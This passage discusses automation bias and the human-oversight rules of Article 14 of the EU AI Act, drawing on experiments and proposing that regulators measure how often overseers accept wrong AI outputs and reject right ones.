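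Romeo and Conti cite a 2024 paper by Ruschemeier and Hondrich for the criticism that the Act does not deal adequately with automation bias. Vicente and Matute also object that current legislation does not define adequate human supervision. The experiments give these critics strong evidence against relying on awareness alone as a safeguard. In the third Deusto experiment, people who had just read that AI can be biased and wrong still misjudged 32% of the samples that the AI got wrong, eight times the rate of people who worked without the AI. Likewise, the pilots who shut down a healthy engine could state the correct rule an hour later.

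Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret and override the output, as well as be aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a police list, it generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. But an overseer who is able to override an output may still not recognise when to do so.

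Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on the share of wrong outputs that overseers may accept. A provider could display a notice about automation bias and point to an override button without knowing whether overseers use it when they should. Regulators could instead ask providers to plant test cases and report how often overseers accept wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones. Requiring both rates would keep providers from passing by making overseers distrust everything.
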